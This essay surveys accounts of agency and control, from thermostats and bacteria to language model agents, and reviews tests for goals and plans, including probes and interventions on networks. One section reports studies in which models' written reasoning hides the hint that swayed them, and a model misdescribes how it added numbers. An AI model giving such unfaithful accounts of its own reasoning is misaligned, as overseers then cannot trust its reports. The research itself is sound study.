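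The definition specifies how much control there is more exactly than whose control it is. In the bedroom example, the success rates seem to measure the householder's control, which she exercises through the device. Shepherd allows that systems and parts of systems can have control without being agents, so the thermostat may have some as well. But an agent exercises control only if the guiding state is a state of the agent rather than of a subsystem, such as the early stages of vision. He calls this requirement "shifty" and relies on an intuitive understanding of it.

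The goals within a plan matter too. Shepherd borrows an example from the philosopher Myles Brand, in which two people follow the same cake recipe, one to get a cake and the other to test the recipe. If the cake is inedible, the first has failed, but the second has learned what she wanted to know. An observer who recorded only their movements could not tell which had succeeded.

### Control from inside, by degrees

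Babcock and McShea, by contrast, begin with behaviour that something outside the system directs. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile uses polarised light from the sky to keep to a straight path, even if it has to climb over stones or an experimenter's hand. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. On this view, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure that guides it, called a field, and the light is the beetle's field.

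Agency appears when the field and the thing it guides both lie inside the same system. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current and one who swims out to escape noisy children both move steadily away from the shore. But the current directs the first swimmer from outside. The second swimmer's wish for quiet, which Babcock and McShea treat as a large pattern of brain activity, directs smaller centres that move the muscles.

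This makes agency a matter of degree. Roughly, a system has more agency when it has more nested levels of guidance and more guidance systems running side by side. A stone has next to none, a bacterium has a little, and the beetle has more, with separate systems for following the light, avoiding obstacles and responding to smells. Babcock and McShea add that nesting makes a high degree of agency possible but does not guarantee it. This qualification is sensible, since a company can add layers of managers and end up with less control over what it does.

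On Babcock and McShea's account, a bacterium has more agency when there is no sugar gradient to guide it, because only its own internal workings then determine where it goes. Writers who base agency on self-maintenance would probably not count this wandering as agency, since it does nothing to keep the bacterium alive. Babcock and McShea accept that the bacterium will eventually starve, and say that more agency is not always better.

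The result follows from their definition of control, which Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. On this definition, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B, whether or not B reaches a target state. If control instead means bringing something to a target state, the wandering bacterium may control how its flagella turn, but it does not control where it ends up.

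Babcock and McShea also hold that a hurricane has some agency, because its large-scale rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. They willingly accept this result, which most people would consider too inclusive, because they see no reason to limit agency to living things.

In this account, whether a system directs itself depends on where the system ends, and they admit that this line can be hard to draw. An ant might be an agent or mainly a part of the colony's agency. A thermostat on its own has little inside it, and the air of the room is an external field that directs it. If we count the room as part of the system, the same air becomes an internal field and the system directs itself, although only the boundary has changed.

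### Applying the accounts to the nine cases

The four accounts were not designed for all nine cases, so some of these verdicts are uncertain.

| Case | Does it maintain itself? | Does it govern itself by a map? | Does it reliably carry out a plan? | Does it contain nested control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No, it has no plan | Next to none |
| Loaded die | No | No | No, unless the weight counts as a plan | Next to none |
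| Music box | No | No | Only while all its parts work, if the pins count as a plan | Very little |
| Thermostat | No | No | Often, if a target is enough for a plan | Little, unless the room is part of it |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | To some extent, on the same condition | Some, and more without a gradient |
| Lookup-table machine | No | Probably not, since it stores replies and no model of its situation | Yes, within the length of its list, if the entries count as plans | Little |
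| Person | Yes | Yes, though not when coughing | Yes, to a degree that varies with the task | A great deal |
| Chatbot answering once | No | Doubtful | Perhaps, if something in it amounts to a plan | Unclear |
| Language model agent | No | Perhaps, with its record of the task as the map | Perhaps, and its success rates are easy to measure | Depends on whether the surrounding program is part of it |

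The thermostat's target is a particular problem for Shepherd's account, because he holds that a goal alone does not make a plan. But he allows a plan to have only one step, so "switch on the heater when it is cold" might count as a plan.

Ismael's ship is the most helpful comparison for the language model agent. The surrounding program feeds the model a record that combines earlier steps with new results, much as the ship's map combines the crew's readings. If that comparison is right, the system that might govern itself is the model together with the program, because the model depends on the program as the crew depends on its instruments to steer. It still matters whether the model uses the record to keep track of its progress, and having the right kind of record does not prove that it does.

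The user still chose the task. But the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned at the 2026 symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are themselves shaped by biology and upbringing. A programmer who fixes a bug because her manager told her to is still in control of her work. This may be partly because she has other concerns and can weigh the task against them. She will stop if the fire alarm rings, and she may refuse if the fix would expose customers' private data.

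An assigned goal might therefore become a system's own to the extent that the system can weigh it against other goals and give it up. Ownership would depend more on how the system handles the goal now than on where the goal came from. The office robot would meet this standard to a small extent if it were programmed to abandon a delivery whenever its battery ran low, although a programmer would have decided in advance which goal took priority.

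## 2018 to 2026: formal tests for agents

Careful observers could disagree about whether a system can weigh a goal against others and give it up, because the answer is partly a matter of interpretation. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Many of them discuss the thermostat, and they disagree about whether it counts as an agent.

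### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed comparing two ways of explaining a record of what a system sensed and did. A device hypothesis is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. The test is purely behavioural and treats the two kinds of explanation as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives:

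P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability of the recorded outputs under the agent hypotheses, and D is their average probability under the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device hypotheses predict each move from the direction of the last move and whatever lies directly ahead. At first they give each move a probability of 1/4. Each time the triangle repeats a move in the same situation, the probability of that move rises, to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The agent hypotheses give each balloon a 1/4 chance of being the goal. For the correct balloon, the probability of the best move starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on, as long as the triangle keeps making the best move.

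Suppose the triangle is already moving right and goes six more squares along a passage towards the magenta balloon, with the other three balloons so far behind it that we can ignore them:

D = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84

A = 1/4 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7) = 1/28

The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 3/4. Suppose instead that the balloon is down a side passage. The triangle moves three squares right, turns down although the way ahead is clear, and moves two more squares down. A is still 1/28, because every move was the best one. D drops to 1/1400, because nothing directly ahead explains the turn and the device hypotheses don't specify in advance what the triangle does when it is moving down. The probability that it is an agent rises to 50/51, or about 98%.

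The paper reports the results below. The cost is the negative natural logarithm of the probability (A or D), so a lower cost means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
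| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

A clumsy route to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's, which seems right. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent cost is 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device. The formula has no third option, so it classifies the random path confidently even though neither kind of hypothesis explains that path well. The wall-following result also depends on the list of goals, which contained only the four balloons. If the list had included "avoid walls", the result might have been closer.

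Orseau and colleagues explain why a thermostat is a borderline case, though they did not run the test on one. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, and in ordinary conditions they predict the same switching. More observation would therefore not favour either description, and the result would depend on how probable each was considered before any observation.

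In the general version of the test, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting probability. Another variant also penalises long computations. Orseau and colleagues noticed that this variant does not penalise the planning in agent hypotheses, so nearly everything might look like an agent. They suggested a heavier penalty on describing goals to compensate. This is a sensible repair, but a slightly different penalty would move the border between agents and non-agents.

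### Internal search and the bottle cap

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, contains a network that can play well by reacting to each position without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues think the network lends itself to being described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its numerical settings.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed an internal-structure criterion that would probably exclude the same network. They were concerned that training might produce a system that optimises for something its designers never chose. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A chess program that scores moves by counting squares meets this criterion, but a thermostat does not, because it never compares alternatives.

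An example in Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* helped to motivate this approach. Filan thinks a bottle cap does not optimise for keeping water in the bottle, because it is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay there. But the cap would count as an optimiser if we said that a system optimises for a result to the extent that the result is better achieved than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A cap on a bottle keeps the water in much more reliably than no cap or a loose one would.

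The example refutes only definitions that rely on this comparison alone. Filan admits that it leaves the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version intact, because that version also depends on whether "optimiser" is the simpler description, and a cap is more simply described as a rigid object. The example does not affect the agents-and-devices test for the same reason, or a definition based on internal search, since nothing inside a cap searches.

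Filan's second example is his liver, which is complicated and so harder to rule out as an optimiser on grounds of simplicity. It would be odd to say that his liver optimises his bank balance, even though he would be dead and earning nothing without it, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer.

One reader replied that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and link what it senses to what it does in a way that improves some result. The cap senses nothing and has only one option. The liver responds to the blood but not to the bank account. The reply handles both examples well, but it also seems to make the thermostat count as an optimiser again.

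The comparison can also wrongly exclude someone who is optimising. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes someone who plays Go fairly well while, unknown to him, a master stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Without the player, his side would be more likely to win, so by the simple comparison he is not optimising to win, although he is thinking hard about how to win.

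A reader of that post adds the case of Alice, who lives in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. If we inferred her goal only from what the button does, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings, so a test also has to consider the agent's beliefs.

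Requiring internal search avoids these cases, but "search" and "explicitly represented" also need definitions. Block's lookup-table machine searches a list for the entry that matches the conversation so far. It would count as an optimiser if we said that its objective scores a match as 1 and everything else as 0. Filan wanted a definition that one could check from a program's code without running it. He wrote in a later review of his post that nobody had produced one, as far as he knew.

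### When actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) gives an informal definition on which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its choices had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition.

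A causal graph makes the test easier to apply. For a thermostat, one arrow runs from the temperature reading to the switch, and another from the switch to the later temperature. Each arrow has a mechanism. The first arrow's mechanism is the thermostat's rule, which turns the switch on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. The second's is the wiring, which makes the heater run when the switch is on. We can then add the two mechanisms to the graph as variables, and draw an arrow from the wiring to the rule if changing the wiring would change the rule.

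Suppose someone reverses the wires, so that the heater runs when the switch is off and stops when it is on. If the room is at 17 °C, the thermostat switches to "on", which stops the heater. The room gets colder, and the switch stays on because the reading is still below 19.5 °C. If the room starts at 21 °C, the thermostat switches to "off" and heats the room further. Its rule is the same as before the wires were reversed, so no arrow runs from the wiring to the rule and the thermostat fails the test. By contrast, a person whose hot and cold shower taps are swapped will soon turn the other tap.

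If the graph includes the thermostat's designer, changing the wiring does change the rule, because she would have built a thermostat with the opposite rule had she known that the heater would run when the switch was off. The thermostat itself is the same as before. The designer does the adapting, but a graph that left her out would make the rule seem to adapt by itself. The test's result therefore depends on whether we apply it to a finished thermostat or to the whole process that produces thermostats.

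The same difficulty arises for a trained network. If it had been trained in a world where its actions had different effects, it would have learned a different policy. But after training, the network may keep its old policy even when that policy fails. Someone who counts training as part of the system will get a different answer from someone who tests only the finished network.

A thermostat can also pass the test without its designer. A few more lines of code would check whether the room has warmed during ten minutes of "on" and swap the "on" and "off" commands if it has cooled. This adaptation is modest, and some people will think it shows the test is still too easy.

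Miehling and colleagues turn the idea into three conditions, which they say systems can meet to different degrees. The system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent how its actions are related to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They classify an ordinary thermostat as having no model of outcomes and no ability to adapt. A robotic gripper can change its own settings after a failed grasp, while a language model adapts to the conversation without changing its internal settings. They classified the language model by judgement, without running the test. They state that the conditions concern autonomy over means, not ends, which leaves open whether a goal is the system's own.

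### List's conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which means that it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action. It must also have causal control, which means that its beliefs, desires and similar states make the difference to what it does.

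List explains causal control with his own vote in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" causes him to raise his arm, in the relevant sense, if two things are true:

1. Without the intention, he would not raise his arm.
2. With the intention, he would also raise it in other similar circumstances.

A particular pattern of activity in his nerve cells usually fails the first of these two tests. If a few cells had fired differently, he would still have raised his arm, so the exact pattern is too detailed to explain the vote. List applies the same reasoning to AI. A system has causal control if the best explanation of what it does sometimes includes its goals or its picture of the world, not only the details of its algorithm.

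The office robot that took the yard because it "believed" the corridor was blocked does well on causal control. It would have taken the corridor without that state, and the state would have led it to avoid the corridor whether the obstacle was a ladder or a trolley. But the thermostat also does well if its setting counts as a desire. It would not heat a room at 17 °C with the dial at 15 °C, but it would on any similar day with the dial at 20 °C. Causal control therefore excludes very little without the first condition.

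A computer may seem to fail the second condition, because its complete state may determine what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a chess program finds two moves with equal scores and chooses between them by the last digit of its internal clock. Only one move is possible if we describe every bit, but both are possible if we describe only the program's position, its goal and the scores. List thinks the less detailed description is the relevant one for agents, just as an economist explains a purchase by assuming that the shopper could have bought something else.

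List's view is coherent, but a rough description also leaves six possibilities open for a rolling die, so the view again relies mostly on intentional agency to distinguish agents from dice. List counts a system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as one. He allows that a good explanation may be evidence of a real capacity and not what the capacity consists in. He also considers the objection that language models give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, which would count against their having stable beliefs. He treats this as largely an empirical matter, which seems right, since consistency can be measured.

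### Frames of reference

Including the designer in the adapted graph changed the result, and some researchers conclude that agency is always relative in this way. David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency depends on a frame of reference that the observer chooses. Kagan, Earp and colleagues object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025) that this would make agency a feature of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

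A claim can be relative to a frame of reference and still be objectively true. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Similarly, the finished thermostat does not adapt, but the system made up of the thermostat and its designer does. People who want a single verdict have to agree on a frame, and the facts about the thermostat don't determine which one.

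*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) offers a more extreme example. It defines an agent as something that has parts, builds a model of its surroundings and uses that model in later interactions. On this definition, an atom might qualify if we regard it as a collection of particles but cannot if we regard it as a single thing, so whether it is an agent seems to depend almost entirely on the frame.

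In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) have the observer first pick a set of acceptable situations, such as all those in which the room is warm enough. The system is a good regulator if there is some group of acceptable situations that it never leaves once it is in one of them. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then always interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently.

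A simplified thermostat controls a heater in a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C, switches it off at 21 °C and otherwise leaves it as it is. Starting at 19 °C with the heater on, the system cycles through four situations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. We can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C.

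These beliefs update properly. The belief attached to "on" is that the next temperature will be 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor reads 21 °C, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief attached to "off" includes 21. That belief also includes 20, so it is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget.

However, the theorem of Virgo and colleagues also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so can be read as permanently believing that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range. They call this interpretation trivial because the belief never changes, and contrast it with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. The thermostat is somewhere in between. They do not offer a measure of triviality, so we can use the theorem to determine which systems we can interpret as having beliefs, but not which ones we should. They suggest that one might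 remove the dependence on an observer by studying every possible boundary and goal, or by scoring them against each other.

### A ladder of information processing

Kagan and colleagues want a test for agency that depends on the system alone. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has an internal state, so its response also depends on earlier inputs, but its rule for combining them is fixed. A Class III system changes this rule through its own activity. They consider being in Class III necessary for agency but not sufficient.

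Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class, drove all three with repeating signals, and plotted output against input. The first device, a "thermostatic switch", produced fixed responses with no trace of earlier inputs. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. It traced the same loop repeatedly, which indicates memory. The third was a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, and its loop drifted over time.

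The differences are clear, but the first device switches in a fixed rhythm regardless of its input, so it is more like a heating timer than a thermostat. Kagan and colleagues also place "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is the engineering term for switching fully on or off. An ordinary thermostat should be in Class II because the one-degree gap between its switching points gives it a little memory.

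The border between Class II and Class III is harder to defend. The adaptive memristor changes its sensitivity according to fixed equations. It belongs in Class II if we count its sensitivity as part of its internal state, because its rule is then fixed, but in Class III if we count the sensitivity as part of the rule. So the ladder also depends on how we choose to describe a system, and Kagan and colleagues had objected to the same dependence in the work of Abel and colleagues.

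### Running the tests on a large AI system

Several of these tests need information that is hard to get for a system with billions of internal settings and an open-ended range of tasks.

| Test | What the tester has to observe | Could it be run on a large AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Inputs and outputs, with a list of possible goals and the best actions for each | In a small game, yes. In open-ended work, nobody can list the goals or calculate the best actions |
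| Internal search | Processing that compares alternatives against an objective | Only by tracing computation inside the network, as researchers have begun to do |
| Changed effects | Behaviour before and after somebody changes what actions do | Yes, in a simulated setting |
| List's causal control | Belief-like and goal-like states, and what happens when they change | Partly. Changing the instructions is easy, but finding the states inside the network is not |
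| Reading states as beliefs | Every state of the system and its surroundings, and how each leads to the next | Only for a very small system in a simple simulated world |
| Information-processing class | Responses to the same inputs over time | Yes, but the result depends on what counts as the system |

The changed-effects test looks like the most practical one for a language model agent. Suppose an agent that repairs programs has one command for saving a file and another for restoring the old version, and a tester secretly swaps them. When the agent tries to save its repair, it restores the old version instead, so it gets the old error again when it runs the program. If it inspects the file, works out what has happened and uses the other command from then on, it has adapted its policy to the new effects.

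One success would be weak evidence, since the model might have learned a general habit of trying another command when the first one fails. The tester should therefore use many different changes, including some with invented commands that could not have appeared in the model's training. Comparing changes that reverse an effect with changes that make no difference to the task would also help, because an agent that switches commands in both cases is probably just reacting to something unfamiliar.

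The tester still has to decide whether to test the model alone or the model together with its record of earlier steps. Within one task, the record lets the agent keep using the right command. If the surrounding program then deletes the record and starts a new task, the same model will probably try the old "save" command again. The model and its record together may pass the test while the record lasts, even though the model's own settings have not changed.

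## 2023 to 2026: looking for plans inside AI systems

A language model agent often keeps a plan in its record, written in ordinary English, which anyone with access can read. That makes the plan easier to identify than that of a person hammering, which an observer can only guess. But reading the file is not enough to apply the stored-plan criterion, because the written plan may have little effect on what the agent does, and the network may also contain plans that nobody has written down.

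### Plans in a text file

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues populated a simulated village called Smallville with language model agents. Each agent started with a short backstory that gave its job, its relationships and its goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how the program around the model then ran each agent:

1. It recorded what was happening near the agent, in English sentences, in a file called the memory stream. The file soon grew long, so the language model scored the memories for importance and picked out those relevant to the agent's situation.
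2. It asked the model to reflect, which meant drawing general conclusions from these memories, for example about the agent's values and relationships.
3. It asked the model to write a detailed plan for the day, based on the agent's goals and the memories selected. The plan went into the memory stream too, and the agent could revise it if something unexpected happened.

One agent's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited its neighbours, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its planning. Park and colleagues reported that five of the twelve agents it invited came. Three of the others had conflicting commitments. The remaining four told the researchers they were interested, but made no plan to come on the day. This suggests that an agent's plan affected its behaviour more than an interest it would express when asked. However,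 the evidence comes from only four agents, and nobody tested whether they would have come if the party had been added to their plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in such a file play the roles of beliefs, desires and plans. The best candidate for a belief is an ordinary statement in the memory stream, and for a desire, a sentence beginning "You desire that". They check this against the main philosophical theories of belief and desire.

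Some theories require only the right dispositions. On this view, to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if your beliefs were true. The party organiser did act this way. Other theories require that we can interpret the behaviour as rational, and it would be hard to explain the organiser's many conversations without mentioning the party. These theories require so little internal structure that on some versions a thermometer might have beliefs. Dennett answered that the interpretation must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

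Jerry Fodor's more demanding theory requires internal states that can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled; that cause things to happen; and that largely follow the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the sentences meet all three conditions, and that these agents therefore think in English. They accept that the agents might not have beliefs or desires under theories that tie these states to conscious experience or to the particular way human minds work.

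This is a strong argument about the role of the sentences, but a sentence in a file can have much of that role without being anybody's belief. The words "no milk" on a shopping list may be true and may cause someone to buy milk, but the shopper, not the list, believes that there is no milk. A defender could reply that the shopper also has a memory of her own, whereas the Smallville agent has only its file. That seems right, and it implies that the beliefs belong to the file, the program and the model together, since the model alone would have no information about the party.

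### Hattiangadi's objection

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi took the opposite view at the May 2026 symposium in Canada. According to Facal, she argued that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are not agents in any meaningful sense. In her view, they reproduce statistical patterns in language, and behaving like an agent does not show that a system has the capacities needed for agency. She thought the more immediate danger was that people would treat these systems as agents and trust them too much.

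Her argument was about language models, so it does not directly answer a claim about a model with a memory file. Her earlier work comes closer. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. They also reject the reply that a model's words could get their meaning from the model deferring to human usage.

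If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a plan that a model writes cannot be true, false or fulfilled, so it fails Fodor's first condition. The party goal might still meet the condition, because a person could have written that sentence in the backstory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the agent's sentences to be meaningful and so find intentions in them, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the sentences are meaningful because they think there are no intentions behind them.

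The dispute matters a great deal for moral status, but perhaps less for control. The pins in a music box determine the tune even though they mean nothing. Likewise, a meaningless plan could still direct an agent's behaviour if the agent reliably did what we would expect from reading the plan.

### Whether the agent is stable enough to follow it

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that this reliability exists. They hold that an agent must be something we can distinguish from its surroundings and recognise as the same thing later, with reasonably consistent goals and actions. They argue that language model agents struggle to meet these conditions because of four features of the models inside them:

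- A model is stateless, so it keeps no record from one query to the next.
- It chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers.
- Small changes in wording can produce large changes in what it does.
- It receives everything as text or similar codes, and some information may be lost on the way.

Perrier and Bennett argue that adding a memory does not solve this problem, because the memory is only more text for the model to read, and the model may contradict it in what it writes next. The memory also makes it harder to tell agents apart, because two agents may share one model and have partly overlapping files, and a single agent may switch between files. They respond to the objection that people vary too by saying that a person remains the same person however somebody describes them, whereas changing an agent's written description may change the agent.

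The point about statelessness is the least convincing. If a ship's officer forgot everything at the end of each watch but wrote it all in the log and read the log before giving an order, the ship as a whole would still retain information from one watch to the next. The point about wording is more serious, because a plan that directs behaviour through its content should have the same effect when somebody rephrases it.

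*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. Someone betting on these probabilities would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, and would lose 10p whatever the weather. The paper also argues that the model's preferences must be circular, so that it would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. This would be a defect, but people often give probabilities that don't add up either, so falling short of ideal rationality does not rule out agency.

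A model's statements may also be inconsistent with its actions. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this by comparing the probabilities that models report in diagnosis problems with the actions they choose. If a model puts the chance of an illness at 5% but recommends a dangerous treatment that would make sense only above 50%, then either the stated probability does not guide the recommendation or the model weighs the harms very strangely.

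One could test a written plan in a similar way by editing the file. Suppose a Smallville agent's plan is to be at the party at five o'clock. A tester changes "party" to "library" in 100 runs and, in another 100, rewords the sentence without changing its meaning. If the agent goes to the library in nearly all of the first set and to the party in nearly all of the second, the plan's content is directing it. If it goes somewhere else in half the runs of each set, Perrier and Bennett are right about that agent. They call for measurements of how stable such agents are, and stability could well differ from one system to another.

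### Stated reasoning and actual causes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, usually called a chain of thought, may not show the plan behind the answer. *What's the Plan?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. It adds that 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues extends the finding to newer models trained to reason at length.

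Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

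The written reasoning may still affect some answers. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, but it may be unable to do a long calculation unless it writes down the intermediate results and reads them back. The reasoning could therefore affect answers to hard problems but not easy ones. Neither model is recent, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Hints are also rather artificial. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, instead have models choose between two options that differ in several graded attributes, then ask them which attribute mattered most. Suppose a model choosing between flats always names the rent, but consistently takes the larger flat whatever the rent. The model then wrongly describes a definite pattern in its own choices.

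A language model's explanation of how it got an answer can differ from the computation it used. Researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

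*What's the Plan?* also concludes that if a model writes a rationalising explanation for an answer somebody has suggested, that answer must have been affecting the text before the model reached the end. On this reading, the model's plan was in the network's activity, and the visible reasoning was part of carrying it out.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Finding a plan in a network's activity takes two steps. The first is to find activity that predicts what the network will do, and the second is to change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. A music box shows why the second step is needed. Suppose the tune's notes are printed on a paper label stuck to the end of the cylinder. Someone who reads the label can predict every note, but crossing out a note on the label doesn't change the tune, while filing a pin off the cylinder removes a note. Since the label and the pins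 both carry information about the tune, she has to change them to find out which one directs it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) took both steps with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player on an eight-by-eight grid pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Researchers already knew that it played better with extra time before its first move, which looked like planning but might have had another explanation.

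Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did. To look for such sequences, they trained probes, simple formulas used to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity. Each probe took the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for a square and predicted either whether the player would step there again, and from which direction, or whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction.

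The probes did far better than probes given only the board, so they were picking up information the network had computed. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of internal computation.

All this could still have been true of a label. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Left alone, the network took the short route. They then altered its activity with a simple sum:

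g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and w is the list that the probe associates with a prediction such as "never" or "down". The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the player or the box had moved that way. They counted an alteration as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random numbers of about the same overall size.

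| Route altered | Layer of the network | Success with the probe's numbers | Success with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The player's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely between sets of numbers, so they are only a rough baseline, and the gap for boxes in the first layer is not large. But it is hard to see how a general disturbance could explain the gap in the last row, because when its activity changed, the network took the longer route and still finished the puzzle. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new route that matched the one it took.

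The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show cases in which it seems to drop a blocked route for a longer one, or to send a box to a different target, and they think it searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. If so, it does something close to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues required of an optimiser, although nobody programmed it to search. Bush and colleagues report similar signs of planning in a network with a different architecture and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether this holds for all kinds of network and task.

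### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model produces text one piece at a time, so it might write a line of verse without planning the ending and choose a rhyme only when it gets there. The Anthropic researchers expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit".

The researchers measured features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular words or ideas. In one poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write towards "habit" instead, which also changed earlier words in the line. In another poem, the first line ended in "light", and without intervention the model ended the second line in "night". When the researchers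 added the feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote a line about a meadow that ended in "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

In a random sample of 25 poems, they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. Altering the features at other positions in the carrot poem had no such effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may often write without choosing the rhyme first.

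The change in the earlier words matters more as evidence of a plan than the change in the last word. A magnetic pulse to the head can make a hand rise, which shows that the stimulated brain cells can move the hand but not that they held a plan to raise it. Similarly, a strong enough push might force a model to print "green" at the end of any sentence. A plan should also change the steps that lead to the result, and the meadow seems to be in the line because the line had to end in "green".

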